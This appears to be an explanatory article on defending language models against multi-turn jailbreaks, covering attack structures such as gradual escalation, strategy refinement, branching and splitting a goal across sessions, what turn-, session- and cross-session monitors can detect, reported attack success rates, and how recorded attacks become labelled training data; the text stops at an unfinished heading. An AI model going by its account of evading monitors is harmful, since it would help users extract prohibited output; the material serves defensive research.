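# Defending language models against multi-turn jailbreaks

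## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and what a defence can observe

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to obtain prohibited output from a large language model through a sequence of messages, each adapted to the replies before it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit certain outputs, such as working malware or instructions for making weapons, and train their models to refuse requests for them. The models usually refuse a direct request, but an attacker who works towards the same goal over ten messages may never send one that looks objectionable, which makes the attack hard to defend against.

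### How a conversation reaches the model

In the basic arrangement, a chat model keeps nothing between messages. Each time the user sends one, the application passes the model the whole conversation so far, including the new message. The model generates its reply from this text, so it seems to remember what the user wrote earlier. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Using the Messages API*, calls the interface "stateless" for this reason, and OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes its text requests in the same way. Both companies can also store the history on their servers, so that the application sends only what is new, though OpenAI still bills for all the earlier text at every turn.

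Each request includes the full conversation, so a defender can check the whole dialogue without keeping a separate archive. Over ten turns, a check that rereads the whole dialogue each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 exchanges, while a check on only the newest exchange processes ten. When the user opens a new chat, the request contains nothing from the old one unless the product has a memory feature.

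The conversation history is also input like any other. Anthropic points out that a programmer with direct access can insert assistant replies that the model never wrote.

### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, which doesn't teach it to withhold anything. Safety training comes afterwards. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is a refusal. The model therefore learns a tendency to refuse such requests, but no code checks whether it does.

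In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". NIST counts RLHF and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the application places before the conversation, among the technical restrictions that an owner places on a system. It uses a separate category, indirect prompt injection, for attacks in which a third party plants instructions in a web page that the model later reads.

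Trained refusals are only one layer of a deployed system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists two more: system-level safety classifiers and offline detection, which examines traffic after the fact. A moderation classifier is a separate model that scores inputs, outputs or both for prohibited content. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, Claude itself declines in an ordinary reply, whereas when a classifier intervenes, the reply breaks off and the application receives a code with the category of the violation. The application must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or clear the history, because requests that still include that turn will lead to further refusals.

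### A conversation in which every message passes

In an invented example, a newspaper runs an assistant for its daily crossword. The assistant may give hints but must not give away an answer before midnight. A reader stuck on 4 down asks whether the answer is something to eat, and the assistant replies that it is a fruit. The reader asks what colour it is, then whether it is sweet or sour, and learns that it is yellow and sour. Finally, the reader asks for the first letter, and the assistant gives an L.

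The reader asked only for hints, and each reply was a hint the newspaper allows. By two in the afternoon the reader had the answer, even though nobody had typed the word "lemon".

A reviewer who checked each of the eight messages separately would approve them all. Reading the whole transcript would show what had happened, but it would still be hard to say when the rule was broken. The first two messages are exactly what an honest solver who wants two hints would send.

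*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) puts the distinction formally. A conversation contains direct harm if at least one message realises a harmful intent by itself:

$$\exists i:\ \text{message } i \text{ alone realises a harmful intent}.$$

No message *i* in the crossword conversation meets this condition. A filter that checks each message separately for the condition could therefore make no errors and still miss the leak. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes the malicious intent in recent multi-turn attacks as spread over the dialogue, so that it "resides in no single message".

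### The attack as a loop

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn methods ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge), write all of them as one loop. It has three roles. An attacker, who may be a person, a script or another language model, wants the output *T*. A target model answers. A judge, which is the person, model or rubric that decides in an evaluation whether the attack succeeded, scores the result. The attacker has a budget of *N* turns. For a single dialogue, in simplified notation, turn *t* runs as follows:

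1. The attacker revises its strategy $\sigma_t$ in the light of the history $H_{t-1}$.
2. It writes a query $q_t$, using $T$, $H_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_t$.
3. The model produces a reply $r_t$ from $q_t$ and $H_{t-1}$, and the pair joins the history: $H_t = H_{t-1} + (q_t, r_t)$.
4. The judge compares a candidate output $O_t$ with the goal and gives a score $s_t = J(O_t, T)$.

The attack succeeds at the first turn where $s_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and fails if the budget runs out first. In the simplest version, $O_t$ is the latest reply. It can also combine pieces of several replies, which the crossword would require because no single reply contained the answer.

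The goal *T* appears in steps 2 and 4 but not in step 3, so the attacker and the judge know the goal, while the model sees only the messages. The monitor, the safety mechanism that runs in the deployed system, also sees only the messages, which is why Li and colleagues distinguish it from the judge. The judge has the easier task because it has to decide whether an output fulfils a known goal, while the monitor has to work out whether there is a goal at all. In the usual "black-box" setting, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes it, the attacker also has limited information, seeing the model's text replies but not its parameters, system prompt or safety classifiers.

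The way a conversation is organised seems to affect whether a jailbreak succeeds, beyond the effect of its length, at least for some models. Li and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded for 12% of the targets, and up to ten reworded retries raised that to 18%. A dialogue that began on safe, related topics and gradually grew more sensitive reached 71%. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other three models. A second experiment, on seven mostly older open models, gave less consistent results. On Llama-3, questions arranged from mild to severe succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for a run of mild ones, but the two arrangements tied on two Vicuna models. None of the models tested is at today's frontier, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for models that are.

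### Four ways of organising intent

Li and colleagues sort the methods into four groups by where the attacker puts the harmful intent. Many methods belong to two or three groups.

In dialogue escalation, the attacker uses the early turns to establish a harmless subject or an innocent purpose, so that a request that would have stood out at the start looks like the natural next step. Breaking a task into small questions within one conversation, as the crossword reader did, is also dialogue escalation.

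In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal but changes the approach. If the assistant had declined to give the first letter, the reader might have asked for a rhyme. The attacker can write the sequence of approaches in advance, have an algorithm choose each one from the scores of earlier attempts, or have a second language model read the refusals and plan around them.

In a branching attack, the attacker pursues the same goal in several related dialogues, abandoning those that stall and extending those that make progress. Information must pass between the branches, so ten independent attempts are not a branching attack.

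In session splitting, the attacker divides the goal into parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation that contains nothing of the others, and combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people seeking remote jobs under false identities, who asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, both very common requests to an assistant.

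### What a monitor can observe

Observation scope is how much a defence can observe: one turn, one whole session, or several linked sessions. The table shows what each scope makes possible in principle, following Li and colleagues' analysis.

| Organisation of intent | Turn-level monitor | Session-level monitor | Cross-session monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating a dialogue | Only if one message or reply gives the goal away | Yes, from the direction of the dialogue | Yes, though one session is enough |
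| Refining a strategy | Sometimes, when a single attempt is blunt enough | Yes, from the sequence of attempts | Yes, though one session is enough |
| Branching over dialogues | Only if one message or reply gives the goal away | Single branches at best, never the search as a whole | Yes, if it links the branches |
| Splitting a goal across sessions | No, if every part looks harmless | No, for the same reason | Yes, if it links the sessions and combines their parts |

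Of the 45 methods in Li and colleagues' catalogue, observing individual turns is enough to expose the intent of 6, while 28 require a full session and 11 require linked sessions or branches. These are judgements that two reviewers made from reading the papers, agreeing on 40 methods before they discussed the rest. Nobody ran a monitor on the attacks to see whether it caught them. Li and colleagues ran no controlled experiments on branching or splitting because they found no suitable implementation.

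Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested splitting by giving nine models two harmful tasks, each already broken into parts, and varying only the delivery. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they were spread over the turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when they were spread over separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts were spread further apart. However, splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the study covered only two tasks.

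The "if" in the last column of the table matters because a service can only link sessions that it has some reason to connect, most obviously a shared account. Isak and Dressman link sessions by user ID and assume the attacker stays on one account, so their design doesn't cover an attacker who uses several. A wider scope also means storing and analysing more of what innocent users write.

A monitor with session-level scope can still detect an attack too late, for example if it recognises the crossword leak only after the letter L. Li and colleagues suggest that evaluations report the earliest point at which the goal becomes identifiable, and that monitors update their estimate with each new turn instead of waiting for the conversation to end.

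### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, that a judge scores as having produced the prohibited output. If every attempt has a one-in-five chance of success and the attacker makes ten independent attempts at each target, the ASR is 20% per attempt but $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, per target. Li and colleagues report ASR per target. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack succeeds if any reply within the turn budget scores 4 or more. Isak and Dressman report ASR per run, and score each run by how much of the end product the attacker has collected, with the threshold for success set at half. The two sets of percentages above are therefore not directly comparable.

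A defence can get a low ASR by refusing everything, so its effect on legitimate use must also be measured. A false positive is a harmless exchange that a classifier flags. Over-refusal is when the model itself refuses harmless requests. Users may not care which one blocked them, but the developer has to fix the classifier in the first case and the model in the second. Even a low false-positive rate can disrupt many legitimate conversations when attacks are rare. If a million conversations include a hundred attacks, a classifier that flags 1% of the harmless ones will interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations to catch at most a hundred attacks. In its published assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones, and treats multi-turn behaviour separately.

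The last distinction is between static and adaptive attackers. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed. It is easy to run and repeat, but it suits multi-turn attacks poorly because each message in a recorded conversation responds to one particular model's replies. When a new model replies differently, the next recorded message may no longer make sense. An adaptive attacker changes strategy in response to the particular defence. *MT-JailBench* uses "adaptive" in a weaker sense, for an attack that uses feedback from earlier turns to steer later ones. An automated attacker can do this while following a plan that ignores the defence, so a high score against it is weaker evidence than a high score against an attacker that adapts to the defence.

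### The defence cycle

Defenders respond with a four-step cycle, and only one step changes the system that people use.

The first step is to find attacks. Some come from real traffic and others from red-teaming, which is the authorised attack of a system to find its weaknesses. Some red-teaming is automated, with the same attacker, target and judge as in the loop above, and NIST notes that no human needs to refine the attempts. This step adds to a collection of transcripts but does not change the deployed system.

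Next, people or models label the transcripts. Labelling changes the training data, and often the written policy behind it, because someone has to decide whether the crossword conversation became a violation at "sour" or at "L", and whether to label that turn or the whole conversation.

The third step updates either a classifier or the model. Updating the classifier changes what the system blocks but not how the assistant answers, so a mistake appears as false positives. Training the model further changes its behaviour in every conversation, including harmless ones, and a mistake tends to appear as over-refusal.

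The defenders then attack again, and the test should now include attempts designed against the new version. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with adversarial behaviour. OpenAI's own assessment, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, is that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. It bases this on offline tests and a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The defenders add any attack that gets through to the collection of transcripts and start labelling again.

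## Why defences built for single messages fail in conversations

In 2024 the developers of several new jailbreak defences reported attack success rates close to zero, measured with automated attacks that sent the model one message and scored the reply. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four such defences against people who could hold a conversation with the model. These people succeeded on between 52% and 88% of the targets. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that does commercial red-teaming, and are not the Li and colleagues who surveyed the 45 multi-turn methods.

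### Human red-teamers against four defences

All four defences retrain Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Two, RR and CYGNET, use circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model while an adversary disturbs its internal activations, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. None of the models ran alongside a moderation classifier.

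Red-teamers attempted 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. One red-teamer had 30 minutes for each request in an ordinary chat window. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second red-teamer started over. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried the request. GPT-4o made the final check and rejected between 6% and 12% of the attacks that the reviewers had approved.

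For comparison, the Scale AI team ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open defences. The table gives ASR per target request.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% |

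The paper's abstract reports human success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated attack. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but the humans did less well against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks in the team's own tests. The human and automated figures for CYGNET also come from different set-ups, because the model is closed and the team took the automated results from its developers' paper. Even so, CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks and worse against people, so a developer choosing between them on the automated scores would have chosen wrongly.

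It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the conversation itself, because the study replaced programs with experienced people at the same time as it replaced single messages with dialogues. Around 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but nobody asked the red-teamers to try with a single message, so one well-written prompt might have worked in some of those cases. The humans also had several attempts and no limit on queries, while two of the automated attacks could use the model's weights, which the humans never saw. The team warns against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

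The success rates for human attackers may well be lower than a determined attacker could achieve. The average successful attack took between 13 and 17 minutes, depending on the defence, but a real attacker who wants one particular answer can spend a week on it.

The defences also seemed to make the models less useful. In a survey after the tests, one red-teamer complained that RR ruined legitimate questions on any topic near a forbidden one, because certain words made the model produce gibberish. Another wrote that the defended models in general were too safe to be worth using. These are anecdotes from people paid to break the models, but they suggest that the low automated scores came partly from over-refusal.

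The team also tested machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Because the red-teamers had no biosecurity training, they were given 240 hours in total for 43 biosecurity questions, with no limit per question. The share of questions for which they recovered answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than for the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their success rate against any of the HarmBench defences.

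The resulting dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, an average of about 5.4 each. The team removed the model's replies and many of the attacks concerning biological, chemical and computer security. Researchers can apply for access under a non-commercial licence.

### Fifteen closed models in 2026

The models in the 2024 study are now out of date. More recently, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that models need more protection than their makers provide.

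Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. ASR is the share of prompts in the first case and the share of attacks in the second. Nine of the models show the range:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
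| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

The other six models (four Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%. The smaller GPT-5.4 models therefore did about twice as well as the flagship.

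Success rates varied much more between models than between attack strategies. Conley and Chang sorted the attacks into five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over the 15 models, each strategy succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time. Within each strategy, however, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points.

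The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model works through a problem before it answers, and its multi-turn ASR was about half as high. Its single-turn rate fell by only ten points. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because nothing else in the test changed. But it covers only one model, and it's unclear from the numbers whether reasoning helped Grok notice where a conversation was heading or simply made it more cautious. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that reasoning is off by default, so users who never change the setting get the more vulnerable version.

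Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than against single prompts, the opposite of what an earlier Cisco study found for eight open-weight models. In that study, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, with a maximum of 92.78% against Mistral Large-2, according to Digit.fyi. Conley and Chang give no cause for the reversal, but their test design probably contributed. They built the single-turn set around prompt templates, such as impersonation and paraphrase, and deliberately included prompts with high success rates, while the multi-turn attacks use conversational strategies. A model that is unusually weak against the templates could therefore score badly on single prompts and reasonably well in dialogue. If so, the Nova result is weak evidence about whether extra turns help a defender, and the increases for the other models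 don't measure the effect of extra turns alone.

Conley and Chang call their analysis "comparative rather than causal." They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, and they relied on success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails around a model reduce the risk without eliminating it. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much they reduce it.

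### Whether retries explain the gap

The Scale AI team attributes the failures to a mismatch in training. Developers often teach refusals on short, single-turn exchanges, so the model gets little practice at refusing in the middle of a long dialogue. A simpler explanation to rule out first is that a conversation gives the attacker more tries.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

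$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each of six independent tries has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^6$, or about 11%. This is close to the rise from 2.2% to 11.2% that Cisco measured for Claude Opus 4.5 between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For the other models that got worse, we can calculate how many tries would turn the single-turn rate into the multi-turn one. The result is about five for Grok without reasoning, between five and six for GPT-5.2, nearly seven for Gemini 3 Pro, ten for GPT-5.4, and only two for Grok with reasoning. Only the Nova models don't fit, because attacks on them succeeded less often over multiple turns, and extra tries can't lower the chance of success.

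The retry explanation seems to fit Cisco's data fairly well, but *k* is chosen separately for each model to make the formula work, and a formula that flexible would fit almost any increase. Testing the explanation requires setting the number of tries in advance and then running them.

Li and colleagues' survey allows such a test because it compared direct requests with up to ten reworded retries and with gradual escalation. The third column below gives the formula's result for the direct rate with *k* = 10.

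| Target model | Direct request | Ten independent tries, by the formula | Up to ten retries, observed | Gradual escalation, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 98% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | over 99% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 72% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 40% | 9% | 44% |

Retrying added between two and six points, far less than the formula predicts. On three of the four models, the formula's prediction instead matches the success rate of escalation. This must be a coincidence, because the attacker who retried fell far short of that rate. Someone who had seen only the direct and escalation results would have concluded that retries explained the whole difference between them, and the Cisco data contain only those two kinds of results.

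The formula fails because the tries aren't independent. Suppose a model always complies with five requests out of 100 and always refuses the other 95. An attacker succeeds on 5% of the requests after one try each, and still on 5% after a thousand. Real models are less consistent, but an average of 5% usually combines some requests that often succeed with many that almost never do, and repetition mostly helps with the ones in between. The formula therefore gives something like an upper limit for an attacker who just repeats a request under unchanged conditions. An attacker who succeeds more often than repetition alone would allow must be changing the odds from one message to the next.

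All the retries took place within one dialogue, where the model could see that it had already refused. Retrying in a fresh chat each time might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test this. GPT-4o was also the only judge, and when the Scale AI team checked it against human reviewers, it often accepted partial answers and even harmful text unrelated to the request. An escalating dialogue probably produces more such borderline replies than a string of refusals does, so the escalation column may be somewhat too high. However, GPT-4o would have to be a very inaccurate judge for this to explain the whole difference between 18% and 71%.

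### Length, order and adaptation

Even if retries don't explain the gap, length might, because a long history could weaken a model's safety training regardless of its content. The retry condition is some evidence against this, because it produced dialogues of similar length but hardly any extra success. Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly in their second experiment, on seven open models, by keeping the number of turns constant. The questions before each of 50 harmful targets rose steadily in severity, stayed mild or came in a random order.

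The rising order did best or tied for best on every model, but which of the others it beat varied by model. On Gemma-2-9B the success rates were 72% for rising, 48% for mild and 66% for random. On the two Vicuna models, mild and rising questions tied at nearly 100%, while the random order cut success to under 30%. On Mistral the random order tied with the rising one, and on Qwen2 all three were within six points, or three targets. Success rates often differed even though the number of turns was constant, so the number of turns can't be the whole explanation. It is less clear whether a steady rise in particular matters. The Vicuna results would also fit a simpler explanation, in which an openly harmful question early on makes the model more likely to refuse later ones.

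The most effective pace of escalation also depended on the model. A further test spread the increase in severity differently over four steps but kept the final severity the same. On Llama-3, the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96% depending on the schedule. A defender who tests a model with only one schedule could measure a success rate anywhere in that range.

The survey's last experiment compared three ways for an attacker to plan. All three attackers had the same limit of seven turns and the same number of retries. Against GPT-4o, an attacker that followed one fixed plan succeeded on 54% of targets. One that chose among several plans based on the scores of earlier attempts reached 64%, and one in which a language model read the history and decided what to do next reached 82%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest model in the experiment, the figures were 27%, 34% and 47%. Each step up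 also gave the attacker more planning resources, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reading the replies from that of having more plans available.

None of these experiments shows how much the organisation of intent across turns contributes to the success of attacks on the models Cisco tested, and nobody has published results for plain retries on those models.

### How a model represents an escalating conversation

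A model that refuses a question asked directly may answer it after a series of other questions. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked for the reason in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They studied Crescendo, an escalating attack that builds on the model's own replies.

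They used two models, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the version with circuit breakers (RR in the table of human attacks). For each model they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell the tokens (words or parts of words) of harmful replies from those of harmless ones. All the training examples were single exchanges, and the probes were right more than 99% of the time on unseen single exchanges.

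Then they took five successful Crescendo conversations and looked only at the last reply, the one with the prohibited content. Call the prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the replies $r_1, \dots, r_n$. They gave the model the last *k* exchanges,

$$x_k = (p_{n-k+1}, r_{n-k+1}, \dots, p_n, r_n),$$

and recorded what share of the tokens in $r_n$ the probe classified as harmful. The reply is word for word the same for every *k*, so any change must come from the text before it.

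As *k* increased, the share classed as harmful tended to fall. Adding one earlier exchange to the last usually caused the largest drop, though a conversation about firearms was an exception. Replacing the whole history with a blunt statement of the goal raised the share sharply. The probe therefore classed the same prohibited text as harmful after a direct request but as mostly harmless at the end of a friendly conversation.

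This would explain why a defence trained on single exchanges doesn't carry over to conversations. If the defence is triggered by internal signs of a harmful exchange, a conversation that removes those signs won't trigger it. The attack results are consistent with this. In automated Crescendo attacks on ten objectives, the success rate per attempt was 64.2% against the original model and 54.2% against the model with circuit breakers, whereas the developers of circuit breakers had reported an average of 3.8% on unfamiliar single-turn attacks. These results also help separate the effect of human attackers from the effect of multiple turns, which were mixed together in the Scale AI study, because a program held these conversations and still got past the defence about half the time.

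Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted the entire history into one user message, without the markers that show which parts the assistant wrote. The probe results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. At least for this model, the attack seems to depend on the accumulated text rather than its arrival in turns, so the term "multi-turn" looks slightly misleading. An attacker can't easily use this as a shortcut, because someone would first have to write the assistant's replies. When the researchers hid the earlier replies from the model, the harmful share rose in some conversations and barely changed in others, so the model's own words are only sometimes part of the cause.

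The evidence is thin, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They examined two versions of one eight-billion-parameter model, five conversations and one kind of attack. They also can't be sure what their probes detect. A probe trained only on single exchanges might classify a long conversation as harmless just because it looks unlike the harmful examples in its training data. All five conversations were also successful attacks. Without failed ones to compare, we can't tell whether a low harmful share lets an attack through or is merely typical of long conversations. An obvious next step would be to run the same probes on escalations that the model refused.

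## Turning recorded attacks into training data

A recorded jailbreak contains the attacker's messages and the model's replies. Before a developer can train on it, someone has to mark where the conversation went wrong and decide what the model should have replied instead. The developer keeps the prohibited reply in the example when training a classifier to recognise such replies, and replaces it with the better reply when training the assistant model.

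### Where the attacks come from

Developers can collect attacks by paying red-teamers, offering a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report working attacks), searching real users' conversations, or running automated attacks with a language model. The comparison below is inferred from how each source works, not from measurements.

| Source | Realism | Diversity | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
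| Paid red-teamers | High, but with set goals and time limits | Depends on who is hired | Wages, including for failed attempts | Low risk, with consent |
| Bug bounties | High, though the reward shapes the attacks | Wide, but mostly successes | Rewards, plus checking reports | Low risk, with consent |
| Live traffic | Highest | Widest, but attacks are rare | Mostly searching and labelling | High risk |
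| Automated attackers | Limited by the attacking model | Depends on the design | Low per attempt | Almost none |

Developers tend to use their existing monitors to find attacks in live traffic, so any attack those monitors miss also stays out of the training data.

Human attackers produce successful jailbreaks slowly. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,364 adversarial dialogues in Italian. The attackers, 48 master's students in Rome, each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, with tasks that included eliciting bias and extracting a hidden word. Their 96 hours of work produced 185 successful dialogues, or about two an hour, against a model much weaker than current commercial ones. The dialogues are short, with about three attacking messages each, and half use role-play or a fictional scenario. Giarrusso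 and colleagues plan a second round to collect longer ones.

Automated attackers are faster, but a large collection of attacks can still contain little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined a public release of twelve families of jailbreak prompts. In one family, all the prompts shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to the end. To test detectors on different requests, the paper had to build a new set with 850 of them.

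In an early project, *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used human data to make an automated attacker more natural. They trained a model on 38,961 dialogues, published by Anthropic, in which human annotators tried to provoke various models. Developers normally train chat models to predict the assistant's replies, but this model learned to predict the human's messages. The resulting attacker kept to its topic after a refusal, whereas GPT-3.5, prompted to play the same role, often changed the subject.

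### A worked example

Suppose again that the newspaper's crossword assistant may not reveal an answer before midnight. The answer to 9 across is "piano", and the reader can see from the grid that it has five letters. The table summarises a six-turn conversation and gives each turn two labels, one for the question alone and one for the conversation up to that point.

| Turn | The reader asks | The reply | Question alone | Conversation so far |
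|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | what kind of thing it is | a musical instrument | allow | allow |
| 2 | whether it has strings | yes | allow | allow |
| 3 | whether every orchestra has one | no | allow | caution |
| 4 | whether it has keys | yes | allow | decline |
| 5 | for the first letter | P | allow | decline |
| 6 | for the last letter | O | allow | decline |

After turn 3 the answer could still be a banjo, a sitar or a piano, but after turn 4 only a piano fits. The assistant therefore breaks the rule at turn 4, two turns before the end, even though it never writes the word "piano".

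An exchange classifier scores an output together with the input that led to it. Its record for turn 4 could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | No answers before midnight |
| Input | The first four questions and the first three replies |
| Output to score | The reply that it has keys |
| Label | Violation, first at turn 4 |
| Attack family | Questions that narrow down one answer |
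| Attacker and target | Reader 17, 9 across |

The classifier doesn't learn from the last two rows, but the developer needs them later to divide the data into training and test sets.

The record for the assistant model has the same input and two replies. The rejected reply is the original, in which the assistant confirms that the instrument has keys. In the preferred reply, the assistant explains that another hint would give the answer away and offers help with a crossing word. A flat refusal would also obey the rule, but a model trained on many flat refusals might stop giving hints altogether.

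Turns 5 and 6 are awkward because they follow a reply that the corrected conversation no longer contains. The developer can drop them, or keep the original history and train the model to stop giving hints even after it has made a mistake. Keeping them is probably worthwhile, since a deployed model will sometimes make the mistake.

Finally, the developer adds benign twins, which are harmless conversations that closely resemble the attack. If yesterday's puzzle also had "piano" as an answer, one twin can repeat the same six questions with only the date changed. Every reply is allowed because the newspaper has already printed that puzzle's solution. In another twin, the reader might ask for one hint on each of six entries in today's puzzle. The classifier learns from the first twin to check whether the rule applies, and from the second to detect questions that converge on one answer. Without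 these twins, it might learn only to treat questions about musical instruments as suspicious.

### Labelling conversations and turns

The simplest option is one label for the whole conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) labels 98,626 conversations this way, about half of them as jailbreaks. A conversation counts as a jailbreak if any assistant turn contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation, so an attack that the model refuses throughout counts as safe. These labels are relatively cheap and work for a classifier that reads finished transcripts, but they don't identify the turn at which a classifier should intervene. The developer can't solve this by copying the label onto every turn, because that would mark the crossword reader's first question as a violation.

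Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, label each turn instead. Three automated classifiers check every reply, and the first reply that at least two of them flag is the "compliance point" *c*. If a detector first raises an alarm at turn $t_{\text{det}}$, its lead is

$$\text{lead} = c - t_{\text{det}}.$$

In the crossword conversation, *c* is 4, so an alarm at turn 3 has a lead of 1. An alarm at turn 5 is too late, with a lead of −1.

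The compliance point depends on the model as well as the attacker. If the assistant had declined at turn 4 and every turn after, the conversation would have no compliance point, although the reader's purpose would have been just as clear. A developer who wants to catch attempts therefore needs labels for intent too. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) provides similar labels. It makes *T* training examples from a conversation of *T* turns, each ending at a different user message. A Claude model then rates the risk at each point and chooses to allow, proceed with caution or decline.

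Such labels can be useful only from the point where an attack starts to look different from an ordinary conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured this in the models' internal activations and found that harmfulness was hard to distinguish in early turns and much clearer in middle and late ones. A classifier trained to flag the first turn would probably have to guess from the topic.

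The separation was also clearest when the model had the full history. In the Microsoft study of Crescendo attacks, by contrast, the probe rated the same reply as less harmful when the history was longer. Training data may explain the difference, because Microsoft's probe was trained only on single exchanges, whereas *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* also derived its measure of harmfulness from the last turns of multi-turn attacks. The studies differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that detectors need whole conversations in their training data.

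### Making benign twins at scale

Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a harmless counterpart to each attack in three datasets. GPT-4o took the topic from the attacker's first message and wrote a conversation of similar length about it. If any of the three labelling classifiers flagged a turn, GPT-4o wrote another.

Yan and colleagues say this leaves the course of the conversation as the only way to distinguish an attack from its twin. That claim seems too strong, because GPT-4o wrote all the twins and other systems wrote the attacks, so a detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style. Real conversations that touch on the same topics would be a useful check. The dataset of 98,626 conversations contains both real dialogues and deliberately difficult harmless ones.

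Miah and colleagues found some evidence that such examples help. They built 600 conversations that move towards a sensitive but harmless question and used them only in the second of two training stages. On one set of harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse, the model fully answered 85.8% after the first stage and 93.0% after the second, which was almost the same as its rate before any of this training. But the training method also changed between the stages, and the model did not improve on another set of prompts.

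### How judges err

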